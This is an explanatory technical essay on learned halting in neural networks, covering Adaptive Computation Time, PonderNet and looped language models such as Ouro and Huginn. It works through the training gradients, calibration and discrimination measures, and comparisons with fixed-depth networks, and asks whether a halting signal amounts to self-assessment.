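# Learned halting in neural networks and whether it amounts to self-assessment

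## Variable computation and three things a stopping signal could measure

In learned halting, a neural network repeats one block of its computation, and a trained part of the network determines for each input when the repetition ends. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) presented the best-known early form of the technique. *PonderNet* (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021) reformulated it probabilistically, and *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a family of language models called Ouro.

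Engineers mostly want halting because it saves computation. It also raises philosophical questions, because the network computes the number that ends the repetition from its own internal state and so controls its own processing. The first question is what the number measures, which might be how easy the input was, how likely the answer is to be right, or whether more computation would help. The second is whether using the number this way amounts to metacognition, which psychologists define as monitoring one's own cognitive processes and using the result to control them. The third is whether a language model could report such a number in words.

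### Repeating layers inside one token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes each token through a stack of layers, and every layer updates a long list of numbers attached to that token. Piterbarg, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Depth Is a Finishing Stage*, define the depth of a standard model as the number of distinct layers it applies in sequence to each token. This depth is the same for every token, so a model with 40 layers applies all 40 to the full stop at the end of a sentence and to the last digit of a long multiplication. A longer input takes more computation, as Banino and colleagues point out, but a harder problem of the same length does not.

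A looped language model gets around this by reusing the same layers. An ordinary model applies its whole stack of layers, M, once between reading the token and predicting the next one. The looped model of Zhu and colleagues applies it t times, computing M(M(…M(x)…)), so t = 1 is the ordinary model. Each extra pass adds computation but no parameters. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) presents Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model with only eight layers, of which two read the input, four repeat, and two produce the output. With 32 repetitions, its effective depth is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

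A model has to be trained to work at different values of t. In *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, Logan (2026) trained a very small model at exactly four loops and then ran it at other depths. Its loss (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 1.97 at four loops, 6.01 at one and 2.50 at sixteen. An otherwise identical model, trained with a randomly varying loop count, stayed at about 1.88 from four loops to sixteen. Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026) report a similar effect in a larger model, Nanbeige-4.2-3B, in *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*. The model was built for two loops, and when they ran it with only one, its output degenerated and its scores fell to zero.

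In a model that tolerates different depths, some tokens may need more loops than others. In the larger of his two models, Logan found that the median token's prediction had settled by the sixth loop, while the predictions for about one token in ten were still changing at the eighth. This result comes from one training run of one small model. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) reports that on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, choosing the depth token by token beat every fixed depth at the same average compute, for both Ouro and Huginn. Still, a model that can vary its depth may not vary it much. Mishra and colleagues found that most of Ouro's tokens exit at loop two or three, usually at the same loop as the token before, and that the released code runs all four loops anyway.

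Looping differs from chain of thought, the more familiar way of giving a language model extra computation, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before the answer. In chain of thought, each token gets the usual fixed depth and the text so far becomes input for the next token, so the extra work takes up room in the model's context window. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) calls this horizontal computation and calls looping, which adds depth without adding tokens, vertical computation. A model also marks the end of a written chain in its text, whereas the number that ends a loop does not appear there.

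It is unsettled how far loops can replace written reasoning. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) argues that looped models can, in principle, simulate chain of thought. But when *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tested Huginn on GSM8K, more loops improved its score only marginally and left it far behind models that wrote out their reasoning. The sketch below covers only loops.

### The parts of a halting network

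```
input → h0 → [block] → h1 → [block] → h2 → [block] → h3 → answer
                       |              |              |
halting signal        0.1            0.2            0.9 → stop
```

Each h is a hidden state, the list of numbers that the network holds for a token at that point (5,280 numbers per token in Huginn). One application of the block is a step, or a loop when the network is a looped language model. The row underneath holds the halting signal, meaning any number computed during processing that determines whether the network takes another step. In this sketch the signal comes from a halting unit, a small trained output that reads the current hidden state, forms a weighted sum of its entries and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped function, the sigmoid:

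λₜ = σ(w · hₜ + b)

In looped language models, the same device is called an exit gate. If the rule is to stop at the first signal above 0.5, the example network stops after three steps, so its exit depth for this input is three. Real rules are a little more elaborate. Graves also added a training penalty on the number of steps, called the ponder cost, because a network without it tends to run for as long as it can.

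Two more terms come from *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026). The trajectory is the sequence of states h1, h2, h3 and so on, together with the predictions decodable from each. A readout is any rule that picks an exit depth from a trajectory. A halting unit with a threshold is one readout. Others need no halting unit, such as "always stop at step four", "stop when the top answer's probability passes 0.9" and "stop when the prediction has ceased to change". Separating trajectory from readout is useful because a network can stop badly for two reasons. The rule may be poor, or the states may contain nothing that any rule could use. Popescu and colleagues distinguish these cases with forced exits, in which they ignore the stopping rule and score the network's answer at every step.

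### Difficulty, confidence and the value of another step

Forced exits also give a clean meaning to difficulty: the number of steps an input needs before the network's answer is as good as it will get. Confidence is the network's estimate of the probability that its current answer is right, which in practice is usually the largest probability in its output. The value of another step is the expected fall in error from continuing, less the cost of the step. With ℓₜ for the error after step t and c for the cost of a step, the simplest version looks one step ahead:

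Vₜ = E[ℓₜ − ℓₜ₊₁] − c

A network that economises on computation should stop when continuing has no positive value. This rule does not depend directly on difficulty or confidence, though both often correlate with the value of continuing. Three inputs, all based on tasks in Graves, show how these three quantities can vary separately.

The first example is the parity of 40 random bits, meaning whether the number of ones is odd or even. Flipping any single bit changes the answer. Graves gave networks strings of up to 64 bits all at once. Networks that could not repeat a step got almost 40% wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. With learned halting and a low enough penalty on steps, the mean error fell below 5%, and in the more successful networks the number of steps grew roughly in line with the number of bits. Banino and colleagues later trained a network on strings of up to 48 bits and tested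 it on strings of 49 to 96. It was almost perfectly accurate on these longer strings and took about five steps, compared with about three in a version of the task where test strings were no longer than training strings. These results measure accuracy rather than confidence, but a network that is nearly always right ought to end up nearly certain of its answers.

Three steps for dozens of bits is far fewer than one step per bit. Graves had already speculated that his networks handled bits in chunks. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) similarly notes that the number of transitions a task requires can differ from the number of times the network applies its block, because one pass updates every position in the sequence at once. Difficulty in the sense used here therefore depends on both the input and the network, so the same 40 bits can take one network three steps and another forty.

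For a digit in a random ID number, such as those in the markup of a Wikipedia page, the best possible prediction gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1, and more computation can't improve on it. Graves trained a network to predict Wikipedia text character by character and found that it used no extra steps on two such ID numbers, although its error and uncertainty there were both high. The evidence is slight, since it comes from a plot of one network on one stretch of markup, but the behaviour is what we would expect if halting depended on the value of another step. People would naturally call such a digit hard to predict, but it is easy by the definition above because the prediction is almost immediately as good as it will get.

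The last input is a one-digit sum, 3 + 4. In Graves's addition experiments, the network that used the fewest steps took about one per digit, so one step should be enough here. The answer is also certain.

| Input | Steps needed | Confidence after one step | Worth continuing after one step? | Confidence at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of 40 bits | Many | 0.5 | Yes | Near 1 |
| Digit of a random ID | One | 0.1 | No | 0.1 |
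| 3 + 4 | One | Near 1 | No | Near 1 |

The entries are idealised, but they show what an experimenter could look for. A signal that tracks the value of another step stops early on both the ID digit and the sum, even though confidence is very different in the two cases. A rule that waits for a confidence of 0.9 stops early on the sum but never on the ID digit, where it uses every available step without benefit. When computation stops, the parity problem and the sum have similar confidence and similar value in continuing, and differ only in the number of steps taken. Ordinary test questions rarely separate these quantities so well. Short, familiar questions tend to be easy, to be answered correctly and to gain nothing from further steps, so a signal that tracks one of the quantities will appear to track all three.

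Parity also exposes a weakness in the one-step formula. Suppose a network works through the 40 bits one at a time. Even after 39 bits, it has only an even chance of being right. No step before the last reduces the error, so Vₜ is negative nearly all the way, and a network that followed the formula would stop at once and guess. But continuing to the end takes 39 more steps and cuts the chance of error from one half to zero. At a penalty of 0.001 per step, that adds 0.039 in penalties for a 0.5 reduction in error. The value of another step therefore has to include what it makes possible later. This problem is relevant to real gates. In the second stage of Ouro's training, Zhu and colleagues train the exit gate on the improvement from the latest loop. On an input like bit-by-bit parity, such a target would tend to favour stopping long before the network reached the answer.

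### Calibration and discrimination

Testing whether a signal measures confidence requires comparing it with the record of right and wrong answers and checking two things.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the actual rate of being right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it this way: of 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the n predictions into M bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

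ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the fraction of them that are right, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. Suppose a network makes 100 predictions, split into two bins by whether their confidence is below or above 0.5. The lower bin holds 40 predictions, 10 of them right, with an average confidence of 0.30, so the accuracy is 0.25 and the gap is 0.05. The upper bin holds 60 predictions, 45 of them right, with an average confidence of 0.90, so the accuracy is 0.75 and the gap is 0.15. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.11. The network is overconfident in both bins, by an average of 11 percentage points.

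Overconfidence of this sort is common. Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer image classifier from the 1990s with a 110-layer one from 2016. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence exceeded its accuracy. In their experiments, ECE grew with depth and width, though they did not claim to have shown the cause. A network's raw output probability is therefore an imperfect benchmark for a halting signal.

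Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher scores than wrong ones. A network can be perfectly calibrated without it. If 70% of its answers are right and it assigns 0.7 to every one, its ECE is zero, but its confidence is useless for picking out the errors. The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly drawn right answer scores higher than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.3. The right answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

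AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged but may change the ECE a great deal. This makes AUROC the fairer test for a halting unit. The unit in an Adaptive Computation Time network is not trained to output a probability of being right, so a signal of 0.9 does not mean "90% sure".

A signal can also easily pass this test for the wrong reason. Even the best of Graves's parity networks made somewhat more errors on longer strings, which took more steps. The step count alone would therefore separate right answers from wrong ones to some degree. To show that a signal measures more than difficulty, an experimenter has to compare right and wrong answers to equally difficult inputs.

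## The halting unit and the ponder cost in Adaptive Computation Time

Graves designed Adaptive Computation Time (ACT) for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a hidden state from each item to the next. An ordinary recurrent network updates its state once per item. With ACT, it can update its state several times per item, and a halting unit determines how many. Whether the unit's output could be a kind of self-assessment depends on what the unit is trained to do.

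### From halting values to an answer

At each step the network applies the same update to its state. It reads the same item again, with a flag that distinguishes the first visit from the repeats. The halting unit turns the new state into a halting value λₜ between 0 and 1. The network keeps a running total of these values and stops at the first step, N, where the total reaches 1 − ε:

N = min{t : λ₁ + … + λₜ ≥ 1 − ε}

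Graves set ε to 0.01. Without ε, the network could never stop after a single step, because a sigmoid never quite reaches 1. The halting values accumulate, so several small ones can end the computation just as one large one can. A value of 0.6 may therefore trigger a stop at one point and not at another.

The halting values also have a second job. ACT does not simply use the last state. It averages all the states up to step N, and all the outputs, using the halting values as weights. The weights have to add up to 1, so the last step gets whatever the earlier steps have left over. Graves calls this the remainder:

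R = 1 − Σ λₜ, summed over t < N

Suppose the halting values are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6.

| Step | Halting value | Running total | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.1, so stop | 0.5 |

Here N = 3 and R = 0.5. The last halting value, 0.6, is not used as a weight, and any value of at least 0.49 would have given the same result.

Adaptive Computation Time averages over steps because an average changes smoothly with its weights, whereas a yes-or-no decision provides no useful gradient for training. Graves could have drawn the stopping step at random instead, but he expected the noise to build up over a long sequence. Averaging assumes that a blend of two hidden states represents a blend of what each state represents. Graves thought this reasonable, partly because he expected the weight to settle on a single step as training converged,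 which would make the assumption irrelevant.

The ponder cost for the item is N + R, or 3.5 in the example. Training minimises the ordinary error L plus this cost (summed over the items of a sequence), multiplied by a time penalty τ:

L̂ = L + τ(N + R)

The ponder cost adds the remainder R to the number of steps N because N is a whole number and has no useful gradient, while R does. For example, if the first halting value is 0.2 and the second is 0.3, the network takes three steps and the cost is 3.5. If the second value rises to 0.78, the running total after two steps is 0.98, so the network still takes a third step, but the cost falls to 3.02. At 0.80 the network stops after two steps, with a remainder of 0.8 and a cost of 2.8. Training follows the gradual fall in R and ignores the jump that occurs when the number of steps changes.

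### What training pushes a halting value towards

For any step before the last, Graves derives this gradient:

∂L̂/∂λₜ = ∂L/∂y · (yₜ − y_N) + ∂L/∂h · (hₜ − h_N) − τ

Here y and h are the averaged output and state, and yₜ and hₜ are the output and state at step t. Raising λₜ a little moves that much weight from step N to step t, because the remainder shrinks by the same amount. The first term is the effect of this shift on the current error. The second is its effect on later items, through the state the network carries forward. The −τ is the reduction in ponder cost.

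For example, suppose the outputs at the three steps above are probabilities of the right answer, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and no further items follow. The averaged output is 0.73. If the error is the negative logarithm of that probability, its slope is −1/0.73, or about −1.37. With τ at 0.01, the gradient on λ₁ is −1.37 × (0.5 − 0.9) − 0.01, or about 0.54. Because the gradient is positive, gradient descent lowers λ₁, which leaves more weight on the better third step. If the third output were also 0.5, the first term would be zero and training would raise λ₁ slightly.

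The formula does not compare the halting value with whether the answer was right. If a network's error is the same at step one as at step N, training pushes it equally towards stopping whether its answer is right or wrong. This is consistent with Graves's result on the random ID digits, where the network took no extra steps despite its high error.

The halting unit comes closest to learning the value of continuing, but its gradient compares each step with the step where the network currently stops, rather than with the next one. This helps a network that works through 40 bits of parity one at a time, provided it already runs all forty steps. The gradient then compares each useless early step with the correct last one and keeps the early halting values low. But if the network currently stops at step five, all five outputs are equally uninformed, so comparing them favors none of them, and the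 penalty shortens the run further. Steps that the network never takes do not affect the gradient.

The gradient for the last step's halting value is exactly zero, so the value that triggers the stop gets no direct training signal on that input. It changes only because the same weights compute every halting value. When training lowers λ₁, it usually lowers the later values too, and the network may then run for another step.

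### Low expected cost, long computation

Graves did not arrive at N + R by accident. A more obvious scheme would treat λₜ as the chance of stopping at step t, given that the network has got that far. The chance of stopping at exactly step t is then

pₜ = λₜ(1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λₜ₋₁)

and the cost is the expected number of steps, Σ t·pₜ. In the paper's first footnote, Graves says that networks trained to minimise this expected cost learned to "cheat". They set the first halting value just below the stopping threshold, held the following values at zero, and then produced a high value many steps later. The last step carried very little weight in the average. The networks made up for that by making the states and outputs at that step much larger than the earlier ones, so that the last step dominated the average anyway.

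For instance, suppose λ₁ is 0.98, the next eight values are 0, and the tenth is 1. The expected number of steps is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18, but the network runs ten steps because the running total stays at 0.98, below 0.99, until the tenth. If the output at step one has size 1 and the output at step ten has size 500, they contribute 0.98 and 0.02 × 500 = 10 to the average.

Under N + R, the same network's ponder cost would be 10.02. Since R lies between 0 and 1, moving weight between steps can never lower the cost by as much as one step adds, so this formula closes most of the loophole. But it does not make the halting values trustworthy. In this network, λ₁ = 0.98 suggests that it had nearly finished after one step, but the computation that determined its answer came later. The network had learned to use the value to lower its ponder cost, and training never penalised the value for being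 misleading. A halting value is therefore weak evidence about a network's progress until someone forces the network to stop at that step and scores the answer.

Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov (2017), in *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time*, describe the same failure and call ACT an ad hoc approximation to a properly probabilistic model. Their model treats the number of steps as a random choice and, in its exact form, outputs only the state from the chosen step, so enlarging a state with little weight has no benefit. Once trained, their networks can stop at the first halting value above 0.5. Performance fell when they applied the same rule to ACT networks. A high halting value in an ACT network evidently did not mean that the current state was good enough to use by itself.

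A similar gap appears in recent language models without any trick of scale. In *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, Wu, Heo and Tan (2026) trained models with up to eight loops on a weighted mixture of the states from every loop. The halting probabilities came from a later formula than ACT's, but the mixture served the same purpose. In a 370-million-parameter model, the probabilities implied an average of 3.7 loops per token. When Wu and colleagues let each token stop once its accumulated probability reached 90%, tokens ran an average of 7.8 loops. Part of the reason is that a token with 18% of its probability on the eighth loop cannot reach 90% any earlier, however low the average is.

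The other part lies in the training, which required a good prediction only from the mixture of states, not from any single one. When Wu and colleagues fed the model only the state at which a token stopped, its error rose by about 0.2 bits per byte of text, which is most of the 0.24-bit gap between their smallest model and one about nine times its size. In these models, at least, the weight had not settled on one step as Graves expected it would.

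### Choosing the time penalty

The penalty τ sets the trade-off between error and computation, and Graves admits that there is no obvious way to choose it. He trained 20 networks at each of a range of values. On parity, penalties of 0.03 or less brought the mean error below 5%. On a task that chained up to ten logical operations, penalties of 0.01 or less cut the error from about 20% to virtually zero. Higher penalties drove the networks down to a single step, so they behaved as if they had no halting unit. On sorting, the best penalty only cut the error from about 12% to about 6%, and those networks used roughly nine times as much computation. Every penalty worked on the addition task, but none made much difference when the networks predicted Wikipedia text.

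At low values of the penalty τ, networks trained on parity that differed only in their random starting weights reached correct solutions with widely varying numbers of steps. The number of steps a network takes therefore depends on the penalty and on chance in training as well as on the input, so comparing the raw step counts of two networks is little help in judging which one an input was harder for.

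The penalty sometimes fails to control how many steps a network takes. Eyzaguirre and Soto, in *Differentiable Adaptive Computation Time for Visual Reasoning*, added ACT to a network that answers questions about computer-generated scenes and normally takes twelve steps. Graves had expected an unpenalised network to run for as long as it could. With the penalty at zero, theirs took 3.2 steps on average and scored 95.8%, against 98.6% for the best version with a fixed number of steps. Changing the penalty did not change the number of steps. Eyzaguirre and Soto attribute this to the non-differentiable stopping rule. A more specific explanation, which they did not test, may be that a network that has settled on three or four steps gets no information from the gradient about whether a twelfth would have helped.

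*LT2* (2026), which presents a family of looped transformers, reports a more familiar instability. Small changes in the penalty could make a model halt after one loop on every token or never halt before the limit. Partly for this reason, the *LT2* models use a fixed number of loops in pre-training. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) describes a broader tendency to leave ACT out of models that would once have included it.

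### Halting for each word or image region

*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) extended ACT beyond recurrent networks by applying it to a transformer that repeats one shared layer, which makes the model a predecessor of today's looped language models. Each position in the text has its own halting values and running total. When a position's total passes the threshold, the model copies its state forward unchanged while the others continue, until all have stopped or the model reaches its step limit. Positions that are still running can still attend to those that have stopped.

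The code in their appendix averages the states differently from Graves's formula. It blends each new state into a running average, which reduces the shares of the earlier states at every step. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the three states end up with shares of 0.07, 0.15 and 0.5, and the remaining 0.28 goes to the zeros the average started from. The early halting values in this version are therefore two to three times larger than the shares of their states, which is another reason not to take them at face value.

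*Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (Figurnov, Collins and colleagues, 2016) used ACT to skip layers in image recognition. A residual network is a deep stack of units that each add a correction to the network's current description of an image. The paper's network had 33 units in four blocks, and ACT determined how many to run in each block. In the spatial version, every location in the image has its own running total, so the network can stop early on a patch of sky and continue on the bird in front of it.

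These units have separate weights, which caused a problem that Graves's networks did not have. Units late in a block got too little training to become useful, so the network never learned to run them. Figurnov and colleagues called them dead residual units. The initial number of steps matters a good deal because the gradient covers only the steps that a network already takes. They therefore started from an already trained network and set the halting unit's bias to −3. This gave initial halting values of about 0.05, so a block would run about 21 units if it had that many. Graves had started with a bias of 1, which gave values of about 0.73 and a run of two steps.

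### Fixed repetition as a rival explanation

ACT lets a network repeat its computation and vary the number of repetitions with the input. Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto (2018) separated these two changes in *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* by building a network without a halting unit that repeats every input the same number of times and outputs the last state. They counted a task as solved at 98% accuracy.

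| Task | Network | Solved | Repetitions per input | Training updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | ACT, τ = 0.1 | No | 1.00 | – |
| Parity | ACT, τ = 0.01 | Yes | 1.81 | 53,000 |
| Parity | Fixed | Yes | 2 | 22,000 |
| Addition | ACT, τ = 0.01 | Yes | 5.08 | 899,000 |
| Addition | ACT, τ = 0.001 | No | 11.91 | – |
| Addition | Fixed | Yes | 3 | 997,000 |
| Addition | Fixed | Yes | 5 | 514,000 |

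On addition, a network with five fixed repetitions solved the task in little more than half the training that ACT needed with almost the same average number of repetitions, and three fixed repetitions were enough with longer training. Someone has to choose the fixed number for each task, but ACT also requires choosing τ, and Fojo and colleagues reasonably argue that a number of repetitions is easier to understand. The comparison covers two small artificial tasks and gives one figure per setting, so small differences in training time mean little. It is still a serious objection to using Graves's accuracy gains as evidence that his networks had learned when to stop, because repetition alone could have produced those gains. The objection does not explain why the number of steps varied with the input, but the accuracy gains could not have explained that either.

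Later comparisons with fixed-depth networks gave mixed results. Figurnov and colleagues trained fixed networks to match the average computation of their adaptive ones. Networks that chose one depth for the whole image were less accurate than the matched fixed networks at three of four penalties (for example, 75.05% against 75.69%). Networks that chose a depth for each location were about as accurate as the fixed ones on images of the size used in training, and more accurate on larger images at every penalty tried (78.39% against 77.57% in one case). Figurnov and colleagues attribute the advantage on larger images to better tolerance of changes in scale.

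The best early evidence for adaptive halting comes from Dehghani and colleagues, who tested it on LAMBADA, where a model has to predict the last word of a passage from its wider context. Their adaptive model averaged 8.2 steps and beat a fixed model that took six. To check whether the extra steps explained its lead, they also trained fixed models with eight and nine steps. The adaptive model had a perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the text, of 142, compared with 202 and 239 for these fixed models. Accuracy hardly differed, at 19% against 18% and 17%. In machine translation, adaptive halting made results slightly worse.

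Dehghani and colleagues suggest that halting may have acted as a regulariser, a constraint in training that helps a model generalise. If so, varying the depth might help even when the model stops too early or too late. A useful control would give each position a random number of steps, drawn from the distribution the halting unit produced, because comparison with a fixed-depth model cannot separate the benefit of varying the depth from the benefit of choosing it well.

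Learned halting may also offer little benefit. Wu and colleagues found that a 140-million-parameter looped model trained to always run three loops was only about 0.02 bits per byte worse than one trained to always run eight. None of their models clearly beat the eight-loop one. On ordinary text at that scale, even perfect halting decisions could not have improved much on a well-chosen fixed number of loops.

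The scheme is still used where inputs differ more. *AdaLoop* (Lee and Qi, 2026) inserts a small repeating block between a model's audio encoder and the language model that answers questions about the audio. The design is nearly the same as Graves's, with a sigmoid halting unit, a running total that stops the loop on reaching 1, a remainder for the last step and a weighted average of the states. The loop runs for at most eight steps. The halting unit takes the question as well as the audio as input, so the number of steps for the same recording can vary with the question.

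Their penalty, as written, differs from Graves's in that it adds 0.01 for each whole step and omits the remainder. A count of whole steps provides no gradient to train on. Yet they report that when they removed the penalty, accuracy fell by 0.8 points and the model ran deeper. Unless these changes were only variation between training runs, the code must use a smooth substitute that the paper does not describe.

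With Qwen2.5-Omni-7B as the underlying model, AdaLoop averaged 63.1% over three benchmarks, and a version fixed at four steps averaged 61.4%. AdaLoop took only 3.8 steps on average, but it could use eight on hard questions, and Lee and Qi did not test a version fixed at eight. A variant capped at four steps gives a fairer comparison because it never used more computation than the fixed version, and it still reached 62.3%.

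Lee and Qi also tested a variant that hid the question from the halting unit but left everything else alone, including the averaging of states. Its score dropped to 61.5%, almost exactly that of the fixed version. This makes it less likely that the gain over the fixed version came from averaging, which the fixed version can't do because it has no halting weights. If the result holds up (they give no spread across training runs), the gain depended on the halting unit having the right information about when to stop, which Graves's own experiments could not establish.

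## PonderNet and the exit gates of looped language models

PonderNet keeps Graves's halting unit but treats its output as a probability instead of a share in an average, as in Adaptive Computation Time. The value λₙ is the probability of stopping at step n, given that the network has not stopped yet, and the network's answer is its output at the step where it stops. Graves had tried probabilities of this kind but gave them up because his networks learned to enlarge a late output that carried little weight in the average. Banino and colleagues avoid this problem by computing a separate error for each step's output and averaging the errors instead of the outputs, so the network gains nothing by making a late output large.

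### The distribution over steps and the training loss

The probability of stopping at exactly step n, pₙ, is the probability of not stopping at any earlier step times λₙ, the halting unit's output at step n. Suppose a network can take at most four steps, and the halting unit outputs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 at the first three. The probability of stopping at step 1 is 0.2. For step 2 it is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and for step 3 it is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32. The remaining 0.08 goes to step 4, where the network has to stop. On average it takes 2.28 steps.

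Training minimises

L = Σ pₙℓₙ + β · KL(p ‖ g)

where ℓₙ is the error of the answer at step n. The first term is the expected error. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pₙ log(pₙ/gₙ), which measures how far the network's distribution over steps lies from a fixed distribution g, the prior. It is zero when the two are the same. PonderNet's prior is geometric, which means that it has the same chance λₚ of stopping at every step and an average of 1/λₚ steps. If λₚ is 0.5 and the remainder again goes to step 4, the prior probabilities are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. The divergence in the example is then about 0.27. At the β of 0.01 that Banino and colleagues used, it adds only 0.0027 to the loss.

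The KL term replaces Graves's ponder cost, but it penalizes divergence from the prior rather than the number of steps, so it also penalizes a network that stops much earlier than the prior. Banino and colleagues intended the term to pull the network towards the prior's average number of steps and to keep some probability on every step, so that training keeps exploring different depths. The prior is also easier to set than Graves's penalty, because 1/λₚ is a number of steps.

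During training, the network runs until its total probability of having stopped exceeds 95%, and every step contributes to the loss. At test time, it stops at random with probability λₙ at each step and gives its current answer when it stops. The network in the example would therefore stop after one step on a fifth of its runs, even with the same input each time.

### The gradient on a halting probability

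The loss formula hides a simple comparison. Let Cₙ be the expected error if the network continues past step n. Once the network has reached step n, its expected error is

λₙℓₙ + (1 − λₙ)Cₙ

and the slope of this in λₙ is ℓₙ − Cₙ. The network reaches step n only with probability Sₙ = (1 − λ₁)…(1 − λₙ₋₁), and λₙ has no influence on what happens if it stops earlier. So the gradient of the expected error is

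∂(Σ pₙℓₙ)/∂λₙ = Sₙ · (ℓₙ − Cₙ)

It is the error at the current step minus the expected error if the network continues, all multiplied by the chance of reaching that step. The table shows this calculation for the example, where the errors at the four steps are 1.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3.

| Step | λₙ | Chance of reaching the step | Error if it stops | Expected error if it continues | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
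| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The expected error after passing step 1 is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.4. The gradient of 0.8 is positive, so gradient descent lowers λ₁, which discourages stopping at step 1. It also discourages stopping at step 2, but less strongly. At step 3, continuing brings no further reduction in error, so the gradient of the expected error is zero.

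In Adaptive Computation Time, the gradient compares each step with the step where the network currently stops. In PonderNet, it compares each step with all the later steps that training runs. Suppose a network works through 20 bits of parity one at a time, so that its error is 0.69 (random guessing) until step 20 and zero from then on, and every λₙ starts at 0.1. The network stops after about ten steps on average, but training runs 29. If the network passes step 1, it has a 15% chance of reaching step 20, so the gradient on λ₁ is 0.15 × 0.69, or about 0.10, in favour of continuing. This would still fail on a 40-bit string, because the error wouldn't drop until step 40, beyond the 29 steps that training runs.

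The halting unit has access to the hidden state but not the right answer, so it can learn at most the average of ℓₙ − Cₙ over inputs with similar hidden states.

### A solved input and a hopeless one

Two of the earlier inputs were the sum 3 + 4 and the digit of a random ID. The error on the sum might be 0.01 at every step, while the error on the digit is at best −log 0.1, or 2.30, at every step. In both cases ℓₙ − Cₙ is zero at every step, which leaves only the KL term. That term is smallest when every λₙ equals the prior's λₚ. If λₚ is 0.5, training pushes the unit towards 0.5 on both inputs, although the network is almost certainly right about the sum and will be wrong about the digit nine times in ten.

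The same holds whatever the shape of the errors. For a given input, the distribution over steps that minimises the loss is

pₙ ∝ gₙ · exp(−ℓₙ/β)

Adding the same amount to the error at every step multiplies all these terms by the same factor, which cancels. The objective therefore trains the model on the relative benefit of stopping at one step rather than another, but not on confidence, because it does not account for the overall size of the errors.

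A halting signal trained in this way could still correlate with correctness, partly because error cannot fall below zero, so further steps can reduce it substantially only when it is high. A low λₙ is therefore some evidence that the current answer is poor. A high λₙ is weaker evidence that the answer is good, because inputs with high error that further steps cannot reduce also get high values. The more of these inputs there are, the less useful a high λₙ is as a measure of confidence.

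Suppose that after one step a network has solved 60 inputs out of 100, would solve 30 more if it continued, and will never solve the last 10. A unit that had perfectly learned relative benefit might give a high λ₁ to the 60 and the 10 and a low one to the 30. If an experimenter scored λ₁ as a measure of confidence, each solved input would rank above the 30 and tie with the 10, for an AUROC of 0.875. If the network would solve only 10 more inputs and never solve the other 30, the same unit would score only 0.625.

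The halting unit also reads the same hidden state from which the network computes its answer. It can use signs of confidence in that state wherever they help predict whether continuing will improve the answer. Real errors are never exactly flat from step to step, which matters a good deal when β is as small as 0.01.

### How PonderNet behaved in practice

Banino and colleagues trained PonderNet on parity with ten priors. It failed only with λₚ = 0.9, where the prior averages about one step. This prior gives the third step a probability of 0.009, so a network that starts near it hardly trains its later steps, which may be why it never learned to use them. Adaptive Computation Time solved the task at only a few of the 19 penalties they tried, and its results varied widely between training runs.

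With λₚ = 0.1, the prior's average is ten steps, yet the trained networks settled on roughly three. This is surprising because a network that has the right answer by step 3 has almost the same error at every later step. If the error were exactly the same, the prior would set each later λₙ to 0.1, and the network would run well past step 3. But if each extra step raised the error by just 0.01, the formula above would put λₙ at about 0.67.

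The training loss itself may cause such differences. As Popescu and colleagues point out, the stopping probabilities in objectives of this kind also determine how much each step's answer contributes to training. A step where the network seldom stops gets little training, so its answers may stay slightly worse, which would train the halting unit to stop there even less often. Nobody has shown that this happened on parity. If it did, the exit depth reflects the history of training as well as how much computation the input needs. The equality between solved and hopeless inputs would also be fragile, because slight changes in their errors from step to step could separate them in either direction.

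PonderNet's main test on language was bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks about short artificial stories. Banino and colleagues used the architecture of the Universal Transformer, which halts by Adaptive Computation Time, and trained one model on all the tasks together.

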